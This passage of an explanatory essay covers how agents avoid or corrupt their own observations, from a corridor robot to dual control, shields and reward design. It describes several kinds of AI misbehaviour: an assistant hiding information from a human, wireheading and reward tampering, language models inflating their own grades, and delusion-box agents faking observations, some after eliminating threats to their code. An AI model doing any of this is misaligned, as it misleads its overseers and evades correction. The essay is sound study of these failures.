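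*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) traces cases where information hurts to the loss of "act-state independence", the requirement that the agent's choices don't change how likely the different states are. Another party can even react before the agent chooses, by predicting the choice. In an example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would pick without evidence and puts a dollar in that one. A bystander offers the person a free note that names the right box and is 90% reliable. A person who ignores the note gets the dollar for certain, while one who reads it follows it and gets 90 cents on average.

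More information helps more reliably when all the players want the same thing. Emmons and colleagues cite work by Bassan and others on games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. In a class of these games that includes every game with a shared payoff, more information improves every equilibrium for every player. Emmons and colleagues then ask what happens when the players act over time and one can affect what another sees.

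### An assistant that shares the human's goals

The paper first shows that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies, one for each of them, involves no observation-interfering actions. If an optimal assistant does interfere, it could instead take the more informative action that has the same effects on the world. The human could then add the missing noise to the signal herself and act as she did before, so the pair would earn the same reward without interference.

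The argument fails when the assistant has private information. Emmons and colleagues prove this with the software list from which an assistant hides the incompatible versions. The human can see which of ten versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible, and she gets a reward of 1 for installing a version that is both available and compatible. She has to guess from the full list but always succeeds with the shortened one. Every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the assistant to hide something, even though it has the same goal as she does.

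The difficulty disappears when the definition applies to whole policies. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. At each step, they select the optimal assistant policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state. Any more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal, since the human could add the noise to her observations herself. But that policy would leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the selection. They present this as an extension of the value-of-information theorem to agents that cooperate. Under the policy-level definition, even doing nothing can be interference. An assistant that knows a door is locked can reveal this by visibly trying the handle, so it interferes if it doesn't try.

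If the assistant can tell the human what it knows, it never needs to take an interfering action either. Emmons and colleagues doubt that communication is enough in practice, because it takes time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

An assistant may also interfere with what a human observes in order to learn her preferences. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a human chooses between two computers with ordinary processors and cares only a little which she gets. The assistant will later choose for her between an ordinary machine and one built around graphics processors, a choice that matters ten times as much. By making one of the first two computers look like a graphics machine, the assistant can learn which kind she prefers. This is interference even at the level of policies. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the human could signal that preference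 through her choice between the two ordinary machines, but they consider that implausible.

They also simulate a shopping game with five products. The human sees one half of each product's value, the assistant sees the other half for some of them, and the assistant can hide products. When the assistant has no private information, each additional product it hides lowers the average payoff. The more private information it has, the more hiding helps, until it removes too much of the human's information.

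### When the later self can't be trusted

The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to use the information well. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives the example of a "compulsive loser", who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst option.

A milder version of the problem affects people whose priorities change when temptation is near. Suppose a snack gives pleasure worth 3 now and causes later harm of either 4 or 10, with equal probability. In advance, the person would reject the snack in both cases, because the harm exceeds the pleasure. But when the snack is in front of them, they give later harm only half its weight. If they don't know how harmful it is, they count the average harm of 7 as 3.5 and refuse. If they learn that the harm is 4, they count it as 2 and eat the snack. Someone who foresees this is therefore better off not learning how harmful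 the snack is.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) prove a general version in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*. Their agent can learn for free how harmful a good is, but can't commit to what it will consume or learn later. It may stop learning partway, and every equilibrium in which it does is strictly better for all its successive selves than learning everything. People also avoid information for the opposite reason, as an excuse to indulge. In an experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk consumed significantly more calories as a result.

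An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can be better off with less information, even if its priorities don't conflict. Emmons and colleagues model a human who chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected payoff and β measures how reliable she is. She picks better options more often, but not always. She chooses between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells her which setting is better, and the full manual also tells her by how much.

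With the summary and β = 1, she compares an expected 4 with 0, picks correctly 98% of the time, and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she sometimes learns that the difference is only 1, and then picks correctly 73% of the time, which lowers her average to 3.86. In this example, a much less reliable person does better with the manual. At β = 0.1 she averages 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because she chooses almost at random unless she knows that the stakes are high.

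If an agent can bind its later self to a plan, these problems go away. The person tempted by the snack could learn how harmful it is if they could first make sure they wouldn't eat it.

### When beliefs are wrong or vague

The theorem calculates the value of looking from the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the corridor robot's sensor has failed and always returns "clear", while the robot still believes that it detects 90% of hazards. At p = 0.1, the robot expects to gain 4.36 by looking. But it will cross every time, for an average payoff of −1, when it could have had 4 by not looking. At this value of p, looking lowers the robot's average payoff whenever the sensor's true detection rate is below about 48%.

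An agent with accurate senses can also misread what they reveal. In an example that Ahmed and Salow adapt from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, a person glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position to the true one and its two neighbours. The person can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, both bets are bad value. If the position is 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so "even" seems twice as likely as "odd", and the person buys the losing bet. The same thing happens at every position, so a free look is certain to lose them 60 cents.

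Ahmed and Salow argue that someone who sees the range from 52 to 54 may not know exactly which range they have seen, and so may be unable to work out that the hand must be in the middle. The standard POMDP rules this out, because its agent knows exactly which observation it received and how likely that observation was in each state. A real system could make the same mistake as the person with the clock if it reduces its sensor reading to a rough label and then treats the label as the whole truth.

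Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when an observation is too imprecise to make anything certain, and even when the agent can't put into words what it learned. The agent only has to regard the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning, which implies that it doesn't expect its estimate to move up or down on average.

More information can also hurt an agent that lacks exact probabilities for some claims. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails, for an expected gain of 0.5. A friend has seen the coin and also knows whether some obscure claim is true, while the agent has no idea how likely the claim is. The friend offers to reveal whether exactly one of "the coin landed heads" and "the claim is true" is correct. Either answer ties the coin to the claim, so the agent's probability for heads goes from exactly one half to anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent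 judges each option by its lowest possible expected value, it would take the bet before hearing the answer but refuse it afterwards. By its present standards, it does better not to ask. Ahmed and Salow note that some rules for deciding with vague probabilities may preserve a weak form of the theorem. Philosophers who think free evidence should always be welcome can treat that as a reason to prefer those rules.

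### When preferences depart from expected utility

Many people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which this is rational. An agent values a gamble by starting with its worst payoff and adding each step up to the next higher payoff, multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least that well. Setting r(q) = q gives the ordinary expected payoff, and setting r(q) = q² makes the agent cautious.

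In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that it can be rational not to look when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the likely gain. The corridor provides an example. Let p = 0.2 and r(q) = q². Without looking, the robot takes the detour, worth 4. If it looks, it has a 2% chance of −100, an 18% chance of 4 and an 80% chance of 10. The value of this prospect is

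−100 + 104 × 0.98² + 6 × 0.80² ≈ 3.72.

The robot would rather not look, even if looking took no time or effort. It can't solve this by planning to look and then take the detour whatever it sees, because after a clear reading crossing will be worth about 4.70, and it will cross instead.

Ye describes the general reason, which goes back to the economist Peter Wakker. Theories like Buchak's reject the independence axiom. Under that axiom, if two options give the same result when some event happens, an agent should rank them by what they give when it doesn't. Looking splits the decision into separate cases, and an agent that rejects the axiom may want something different in each case from what it wanted overall.

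Defenders of the axiom point out that such an agent would pay a bookmaker to withhold information from it. Ahmed and Salow list several replies, including that no such bookmakers exist. They also reject the argument that the axiom must be right because free evidence is always welcome, since an agent worried about being misled has no reason to accept that premise. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* goes further and argues that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about accurate beliefs.

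Ye's solution is resoluteness, which means choosing the best plan in advance and sticking to it. More information always makes more plans available, so an agent that follows the best one can't end up worse off. A resolute version of the cautious robot could look and still take the detour, for 4, so looking would be useless but harmless. Whether rational people must be resolute is disputed. Resoluteness is easier to arrange in a machine, since a designer can choose the robot's whole policy in advance by whatever standard of caution seems right.

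The theorem fails for some theories that use expected utility. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world, even if the action doesn't cause what it indicates. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresaw that the person would take that box alone and leave an open one containing $1,000. Suppose the person may look inside the closed box first. Whatever they see, they will then take both boxes. Looking is therefore a sign that the predictor left the closed box empty, so an evidential decision theorist declines to look. Pettigrew reports a 2024 proof by Michael Nielsen that, in a broad family of decision theories, the theorem holds only for a particular kind of causal theory, in which agents judge actions by their effects.

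### When looking isn't free

Checking something can ruin it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it's dry, he says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Schwarz adds the case of a reader who looks up the villain of a crime novel and no longer enjoys it. Even if the spoiled novel counts as a different option from the fresh one, looking has removed an option and so was not free. Ye's definition of a free experiment excludes such cases because it requires that neither performing the experiment nor learning its result change the payoff of any later outcome. If an agent's reward depends directly on what it observes, then observing something unwelcome is never free in this sense.

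Most often, looking takes time. The corridor robot should approach slowly only if the penalty c is less than the value of looking, which is 4.36 when p = 0.1 and about 0.94 when p = 0.01.

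## When doing the task and seeing the hazard compete

If one corridor in a hundred has a hazard and approaching slowly lowers the payoff by 2, looking for the hazard gains less than 2 on average. A robot that maximises its expected payoff therefore drives up fast, sees nothing and crosses. Its average payoff is 8.90, compared with 7.84 for a robot that slows down and follows its sensor, but it crashes in 1% of its runs instead of 0.1%. The fast robot doesn't benefit from ignorance itself, but the quicker approach that raises its payoff also keeps it from seeing the hazard.

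| Plan | Expected payoff | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Approach fast, then cross | 8.90 | 1% |
| Approach slowly, then follow the sensor | 7.84 | 0.1% |
| Approach fast, then take the detour | 4.00 | 0 |

### A cap on crashes

Now suppose the robot's operator forbids any plan that crashes more than 0.5% of the time. This rules out crossing blind, and the slow approach has the highest payoff of the remaining plans. The robot now looks, even though its beliefs and payoffs haven't changed.

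If the operator's cap on crashes applies to the average over many runs, the robot can pick its plan at random each time. If it approaches fast with probability 4/9 and slowly otherwise, it crashes in exactly 0.5% of runs, which meets the cap, and earns 8.31. It still crosses blind in 44% of its runs. A cap that applies to each run separately, after the robot has picked its plan, prevents this.

A cap can also stop a robot from looking. If the probability of a hazard is 0.1, a robot that slows down and follows its sensor earns 6.36, but it crashes 1% of the time because the sensor misses some hazards. That exceeds the same 0.5% cap. The best single plan left in the table is to approach fast and take the detour. This plan is perfectly safe and earns 4, but the robot neither looks nor crosses. If it could give up some reward for a second look after a clear reading, and the sensor's two errors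 were independent, it could reduce the risk to 0.1% and earn about 5.5.

The fast robot is not reckless under its reward function, which sets the crash penalty at −100. With a hazard probability of 0.01, the slow approach scores better only if the penalty is larger than about 218. An operator who insists on the slow approach is therefore treating a crash as more than twice as bad as the reward function does, so either the penalty is too small or the cap is too strict. It is easy to set the penalty too low, because lost time shows up in every run, while the harm from a crash is rare and may fall on a passer-by. A fleet that makes a thousand trips a day would have about ten crashes a day with the fast plan and one with the slow plan. An operator who finds ten intolerable should have set a larger penalty.

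Raising the penalty makes the robot look only up to a penalty of about 3,900. Above that, the robot takes the detour without looking, because even the 0.1% risk that remains after a look is too high to justify the direct route.

The robot could also be wrong about how common hazards are. If the true probability is 5%, crossing blind earns 4.5 and the slow approach earns 7.18, so the fast robot loses 2.68 per run. The fault in this case lies in the robot's beliefs, which improve slowly because it can correct its estimate only by crossing. Even at 5%, it has a 36% chance of completing twenty runs without a crash.

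### Steering and learning with the same input

The corridor robot can inspect the floor without driving onto it, but other hazards show up only when the agent acts. For example, a driver finds out how slippery a road is by braking or turning. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control in 1960. In dual control, an input both steers a system and reveals how it responds. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) summarizes Feldbaum's view that a good controller needs both probing, which improves its knowledge of the system, and caution, which keeps the system stable. The controller has to balance the two, because too much of either undermines the other.

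Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difficulty with a system that has a single number x as its state:

xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + b·uₖ + noise.

The controller chooses the input u and wants to bring x to zero. It knows a and can see x exactly, but it doesn't know b, the strength and direction of its own effect. Its belief about b has mean μ and variance σ². A controller that treats its best estimate as the truth uses

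u = −aμx / (U + μ²),

where U is the price of using large inputs. This can go badly wrong if the estimate is poor. A controller that minimises the expected cost of the next step instead uses

u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²).

The extra σ² makes the input smaller when the controller is less sure of its effect. That is sensible caution, but the input also determines how much the controller learns. If the noise has variance Q, the variance of its belief about b after the step is

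σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q).

If u is zero, this is just σ², and the controller has learned nothing.

The effect can be severe. Suppose a, x and Q are all 1, U is 0, and the controller's belief about b has mean 0.5 and variance 100. The cautious input is about −0.005, which lowers the variance from 100 to 99.75. An input of −1 would have lowered it to about 1. The controller that treats its best estimate as correct uses −2, which lowers the variance further, but if b is 10, that input sends x from 1 to about −19.

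Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, a name that appears in the title of Wittenmark's 1971 report, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. The controller keeps its input small because its estimate of b is uncertain, and a small input produces too little information to improve the estimate. If b also drifts over time, the uncertainty grows and the input shrinks further. For this reason, the lecture slides in DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) recommend cautious controllers for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, and call them unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

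Unlike the corridor robot, which loses sight of the hazard by doing too much, this controller does too little, and for a different reason. Its cautious rule is exactly right when only one step is left, because there is no later decision to improve, but wrong when applied at every step of a longer task. Klenske and Hennig work out the two-step problem by sampling and find that the expected cost of the first input is lowest on either side of zero, so a push in either direction is better than doing nothing. Planning one step further ahead makes the controller probe without any added reward for knowledge, so the fault is in the planning rather than the payoffs.

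Planning further ahead is hard, however. Even with two steps, the expected cost has no closed-form formula. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) simplifies the random part of each observation and proves that a best policy exists for a related problem with no end date and no limit on the size of the inputs. The proof uses the fact that the squared size of the controller's estimate plus the remaining variance stays the same on average, whatever the controller does. An informative input moves part of this sum from the variance to the squared estimate, while an input of zero moves nothing.

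A controller that isn't probing may still start later, though. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a controller that guards against the worst case within given bounds and adds a random element to its input when it has too little data. In a simulation of an unstable system, the controller does nothing for three steps because the system starts in a region where exploring isn't worthwhile, so it learns nothing about the effect of its input. It then randomises its input for a single step and quickly learns the unknown parameters. Unlike the turned-off controller, it starts probing once not knowing these parameters would hurt its performance.

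Probing can itself be dangerous, as when a racing car tests its grip at the edge of the track. The planner in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer control the danger and the loss of performance separately. It repeatedly generates manoeuvres that would reveal something about an unknown quantity, such as a drone's air resistance or a car's tyre grip, and pairs each with a backup plan. It discards any manoeuvre it can't verify as safe, then any that would lose more performance than the designer allows. It carries out the most informative manoeuvre left, or continues with its last safe plan if none is left.

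"Safe" can mean safe for every parameter value and disturbance within known bounds, or safe with at least a chosen probability, which is a risk cap like the operator's. The budget replaces the usual weighted bonus for exploring. Naveed and colleagues object that such bonuses are sensitive to the weight and can keep the agent exploring after it has stopped being useful. A corridor robot with this planner would slow down with a budget of 2 or more, but not with a budget of 1. The guarantees assume that the planner always has the vehicle's full physical state and that only the vehicle's parameters are uncertain, so they don't cover an unseen obstacle.

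### When looking has a price

Another group of models penalizes the agent for observing. In active-measure reinforcement learning, which Bellinger and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent decides at each step what to do and whether to measure the state. When it doesn't measure, it relies on an estimate that it learns as it goes. Its score is its reward minus a penalty for each measurement, so it measures less often as its estimates improve.

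Krale, Simão and Jansen simplified the planning in 2023 with a rule called act-then-measure. The agent first chooses its physical action as if it were about to learn the true state. It then takes a reading if the expected benefit is greater than the penalty for measuring. They proved a bound on how much reward this shortcut can lose.

Separating the two choices makes sense for a doctor who prescribes a drug and then decides whether to order a blood test, but not for the robot in the corridor, whose physical action, its speed, also determines what it sees. An agent that ignores future uncertainty when choosing its speed will approach fast to save time, and by then it can no longer get a useful reading.

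In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, Ryabchenko and Mou (2025) model an agent that, after taking action a, sees the whole state with a probability β(a) that depends on the action, and otherwise sees nothing. Between observations, it can only infer the current state from the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. It doesn't see its rewards either until the next observation, when it learns their total, so it could do damage and not find out for some time. Choosing whether to take a reading is the special case in which some actions always reveal the state and others never do.

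The value of an action in this model is its immediate reward plus

γβ(a)·(value if the state is revealed) + γ(1 − β(a))·(value if it isn't).

If two actions have the same physical effects and rewards, the more revealing one is better by the product of γ, the difference in β, and the value of seeing the state. The value of seeing the state is never negative, by the value-of-information theorem. If the revealing action is slower, the agent weighs this gain against the lost time, as the corridor robot does.

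Ryabchenko and Mou prove that a best policy exists. They also give a learning algorithm under the common assumption that transitions and rewards are linear in a set of known features. Its total shortfall over K attempts, measured against the best policy with the same limited observations, grows roughly with the square root of K, the same rate as when the agent can always see. An agent can achieve this rate and still fall behind one that sees everything by an amount that grows in proportion to K.

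The simulations use two small worlds, each with six states in a row. In one, the agent should always swim upstream, and it learns faster when it sees less often because it commits to longer sequences of actions and so explores more. In the other, it has to correct its position repeatedly to stay near the middle, and it gets more reward when it sees more often. Both actions in these worlds are equally revealing, so the simulations show how useful sight is in each task but don't test whether an agent would give it up for speed.

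The model also assumes that the agent knows when an observation has failed, which makes the agent safer. Suppose the slow corridor robot either sees the whole floor, with probability 0.9, or gets an error message. With a hazard probability of 0.1, it takes the detour after an error, never crashes, and earns 8.86 before the cost of going slowly. The original sensor detects hazards just as often but reports "clear" when it misses one, so the robot using it earns 8.36 and crashes 1% of the time.

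### Speed, viewpoint and occlusion

Robots with cameras rarely have a separate action for looking, since almost every movement changes the next image. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts perception as active only if the system chooses an action partly for the visual evidence it expects to get. A robot on a fixed route doesn't meet this definition, because its new images are only a by-product of moving. Movement can also make the view worse, as when a robot speeds up to save time and blurs its images.

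If a camera moves sideways at speed v past something at distance Z, with exposure time t and a focal length of f pixels, each point smears across about f·v·t/Z pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a crack one centimetre wide in a floor one metre away covers 6 pixels. With an exposure of 0.02 seconds, the smear at 0.25 metres per second is 3 pixels, and the crack is still visible. At 2 metres per second, the smear is 24 pixels, four times the width of the crack. The robot could shorten the exposure, but the camera would collect less light and the image would be noisier.

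Moving fast also means that the robot has to see a hazard from further away in order to stop in time. Suppose a robot is driving along a corridor towards an opening on its right, where a person is standing one metre beyond the near corner and one metre back from the corridor. The wall hides the person until the robot's distance from the corner is no greater than its distance from the wall. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it can choose between these two routes:

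| Distance from the wall | Distance from the corner when the person comes into view | Highest speed at which the robot can stop before the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s |

The robot sees the person earlier if it swings wide, so it can safely drive more than twice as fast. Task and perception don't compete here, as long as the planner accounts for what the robot can see from each route. A planner that looks only for the shortest path will keep the robot close to the wall, where it must either drive very slowly or risk a collision.

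A drone with a fixed camera has a harder version of the problem, because it has to tilt to accelerate. Accelerating at 5 metres per second squared while holding its height requires a tilt of about 27 degrees. If the camera sees 25 degrees above and below its centre line, an obstacle straight ahead leaves the picture just as the drone speeds towards it. Falanga and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with a perception-aware controller, which plans the drone's movements, within the limits of its motors, to keep a chosen point in view despite the tilt and to reduce blur by slowing the point's motion across the image. Someone still has to choose the point, so the method doesn't help with a hazard that nobody has thought of.

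For a mobile robot, the hazard is sometimes getting lost. In the late 1990s, Roy and colleagues developed a method called coastal navigation, named after sailors' practice of keeping land in sight to know where they are. A robot in the middle of a large hall may have nothing recognisable within sensor range, and visitors block its view. If the distance it measures from its wheels is off by 5%, it can be two metres out after crossing forty metres of open floor. The planner therefore favoured routes along which the robot could keep track of its position, even when they were longer. A tour-guide robot called Minerva used the method for two weeks in the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History.

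Success at the task is weak evidence that a robot observed its surroundings well. Li and colleagues recommend measuring the evidence a robot gathers separately from how well it does its job, and accounting for the time, energy and risk involved in looking. Otherwise, a robot that crossed a clear corridor blind gets the same score as one that checked first. They also warn that the robot may not be able to reach the most informative viewpoint.

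### Shields

A shield is a risk cap set at zero. It blocks any action that might lead to disaster from any state the agent could be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for agents that can't see everything. The shield tracks only the belief support, which is the set of states that the agent's history hasn't ruled out, so it doesn't need the probabilities the agent assigns to those states. After each action and observation, it updates the set to the states that could have followed from the old set and could have produced the new observation.

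The designer marks some states as forbidden and others as goals. A belief support is "winning" if some policy, starting from any state in it, never enters a forbidden state and eventually reaches a goal with probability one. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is also winning. The goal requirement keeps the agent out of dead ends, since a shield that only avoids harm may eventually block every action.

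Carr and colleagues tested the method in six small grid worlds, where agents had to dodge patrolling robots, manage fuel or cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where they were. The table gives the number of episodes out of 5,000 in which an agent broke the safety rules, averaged over the six worlds.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
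| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Shielded agents also tended to learn faster, because they survived long enough to find the reward. In the maze, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. Giving an agent the belief support without the shield helped it learn but didn't make it safe. The results from gradually phasing out the shield come closest to suggesting that an agent can learn to act safely without it, though a few violations remained.

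The zeros depend on the model. For a shield that only avoids harm, the model must include every transition that can happen, and extra ones only make the shield stricter. For a shield that also guarantees reaching a goal, the model must have exactly the right set of possible transitions. The probabilities can be wrong in either case, but the model must be right about what the sensors can miss. If the model of the corridor treats the floor sensor as perfect, the shield will remove "hazard" from the belief support after every clear reading, and the robot will drive onto one hazard in ten.

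Building a shield is also slow, since a world with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) report that a shield for a maze of 257 states took 6,314 seconds and that the computation for a maze of 401 states timed out. Splitting the larger maze into overlapping parts and shielding each took 1,605 seconds. They repeat the warning that an agent may break the rules if the model has the wrong structure.

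A shield makes an agent look only if looking can rule the hazard out completely. In the original corridor it can't, because the robot can get a clear reading even when there is a hazard. The shield therefore keeps the robot safe by always blocking the crossing. The robot takes the detour every time, and slowing down to look would only waste time.

A sensor that never misses reverses the result. Suppose again that the probability of a hazard is 0.01 and that approaching slowly reduces the reward by 2. Without a shield, crossing blind already has an expected reward of 8.90, so a perfect look adds only 1.04 and the robot drives up fast. With a shield, a robot that hasn't looked must take the detour, for a reward of 4, while one that has looked can cross whenever the floor is clear. Looking now adds 5.94, so the robot slows down. The shield removes the option of crossing blind, so the ordinary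 reward for crossing gives the robot a reason to look, even though the shield doesn't require it to.

Carr, Junges and colleagues show this happening in a world where the agent has to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot. The agent sees only nearby squares, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point in their example, the shield blocks moves to the south and east because the other robot might be there, and the agent scans. This is only one illustrated episode, and elsewhere in the same world the agent took another move that was just as good. The shield also doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the exit quickly. An agent choosing actions at random reached the exit in only 8% of episodes with the shield and 1% without it. A trained agent did only slightly better with the shield than without it, partly because the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely.

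A shield can even block an action the agent needs in order to see. Carr and colleagues mention that switching on a light is usually safe, but not during a gas leak. If the agent can't rule out a leak, a shield will stop it from turning on the light, so it can't see what else is in the room. It would first need a safe way to check for gas.

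## Objectives that reward not seeing

The agents described so far became less able to see hazards because they were pursuing something else, such as a quicker trip. An objective can also reward an agent directly for not seeing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes, which it can achieve either by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes.

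Suppose an office has ten messes, a cleaning robot can clear one per step, and after each step the robot loses a point for every mess still in view. It loses 45 points if it cleans the whole office and none if it covers its camera at the start. If one of the messes is a wet patch at the top of the stairs, covering the camera leaves it there. The robot can prefer this even if it believes the office is still dirty, because its reward depends on what the camera returns and not on the state of the floor. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the robot may think the office is clean, but a robot that updates its beliefs correctly keeps its earlier estimate of the mess when its camera goes dark.

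A standard POMDP doesn't reward an agent for not seeing, because its reward R(s, a) depends on the true state rather than on what the agent observes. The cleaning robot loses reward when it sees a mess, so the theorem that free information can't lower expected reward doesn't apply to it.

Designers use such rewards because they often have nothing better. Nobody has a perfect measure of a clean office, so designers reward what the robot's sensors can detect. Amodei and colleagues note that, in principle, some reward function over the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true goal, since the agent's history determines its belief state. But that function often depends on long stretches of history in complicated ways, which makes it prohibitively hard to use.

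If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, capping the reward doesn't help, because the robot can earn the same maximum by closing its eyes as by cleaning. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a related case, in which agents had a bounded reward modelled on satiation. They solved a grid puzzle in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they also had an action for tampering with the reward. Rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans would give it a reason to look, but also a reason to make messes.

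*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves a result about rewards between 0 and 1 that depend only on observations. Suppose one action always produces an observation worth 1, while actions that do the task earn at most r on average, with r below 1. An agent that always takes the first action gets the highest possible reward at every step. An agent that does the task even once loses at least 1 − r on average, and it can't make up the loss later because no reward exceeds 1. The proof requires the first action to be available in every state, which is usually true of closing one's eyes.

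They also trained two small language models, using either an external score or the model's own grade as the reward. On a summarising task, one model's grades for its own work rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When it was trained on the external score, its accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they did.

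### A fine for hazards in the log

A small change to the reward gives the corridor robot a similar incentive. Slowing down no longer reduces the reward, and the probability of a hazard is 0.1. The operator gives the robot 10 points for crossing and 4 for taking the detour, even if it crashes, but deducts 20 if it crosses a spot that its own log lists as hazardous. The rule sounds reasonable because it punishes the robot for ignoring a warning and the operator can easily check the log.

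If the robot approaches fast, its log stays empty and it crosses for 10. If it approaches slowly, it gets an alarm 9% of the time and takes the detour, because crossing would earn 10 − 20 = −10. The other 91% of the time it crosses. Its average is therefore

0.09 × 4 + 0.91 × 10 = 9.46.

| Plan | Average under the logging rule | Average if a crash counts as −100 | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
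| Approach fast, then cross | 10.00 | −1.00 | 10% |
| Approach slowly, then follow the sensor | 9.46 | 8.36 | 1% |

The robot does better under this rule by driving up blind. The fast approach no longer saves time, so its only advantage is keeping the log empty. People are similarly tempted not to look when a rule punishes only those who knew of a danger.

Raising the fine, even to 20,000, changes neither average, because a robot that looks takes the detour after every alarm and never incurs the fine. A better sensor makes the problem worse, because the robot gives up 6 every time the sensor detects a hazard. With a perfect sensor, looking earns only 9.40. Checking the log won't expose the problem either, since the log never shows a robot that crosses without looking ignoring a warning.

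### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau considered an agent with complete control over its observations. Every signal from the world first passes through a "delusion box", which initially leaves signals unchanged but which the agent can program to output anything. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

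| Agent | What it maximises | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that arrives with its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early arrival of observations that match its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Leaves it alone most of the time |

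The reward-seeking agent may at first be unsure whether the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the box is the better choice once the probability that it exists exceeds 1 in 128.

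The prediction-seeking agent prefers to avoid the real world's many surprises. It makes fewer mistakes learning that its world contains a box than learning everything else about that world, so it discovers the box while the world is still hard to predict. From then on, it can supply itself with a signal it always predicts correctly. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers surprises because it learns most from them, and it learns nothing new about the world behind the box from a signal it wrote itself.

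Of the three agents that use the box, the reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only the reward signal, so it can still see everything else, including hazards. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer perceive the world.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, but such an agent may still be bad at noticing hazards. It may spend its time on whatever is most informative, like the corridor robot that reads door signs instead of checking the floor, and it may also learn a great deal by doing damage.

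### When the world can destroy the agent

The agents in this first analysis can't die, so they lose nothing by no longer perceiving the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which can leave the agent unable to pursue its objective. They also add a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code. This agent has a reason to watch for anything that might change its code, and the delusion box can't provide that information, so it will generally not use the box. The exceptions are unusual environments in which agents are attacked for not using it.

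Once the reward-seeking agent has set its reward to the maximum, it can lose that reward only if something changes its code. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that its best behaviour is identical to the survival agent's. It can fake its reward and still watch for threats, since the two use different parts of its observations. The prediction-seeking agent can't do both, because the information it must let in from the world to stay alive causes prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding or eliminating threats, and then switch on the box.

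Suppose a crash in the logged-hazard corridor also wrecks the robot, so that it loses W, the reward it would have earned in later trips. Crossing blind is now worth 10 − 0.1W, and looking is worth 9.46 − 0.01W. The robot prefers to look whenever W is greater than 6, a threshold lower than the reward for one clear crossing.

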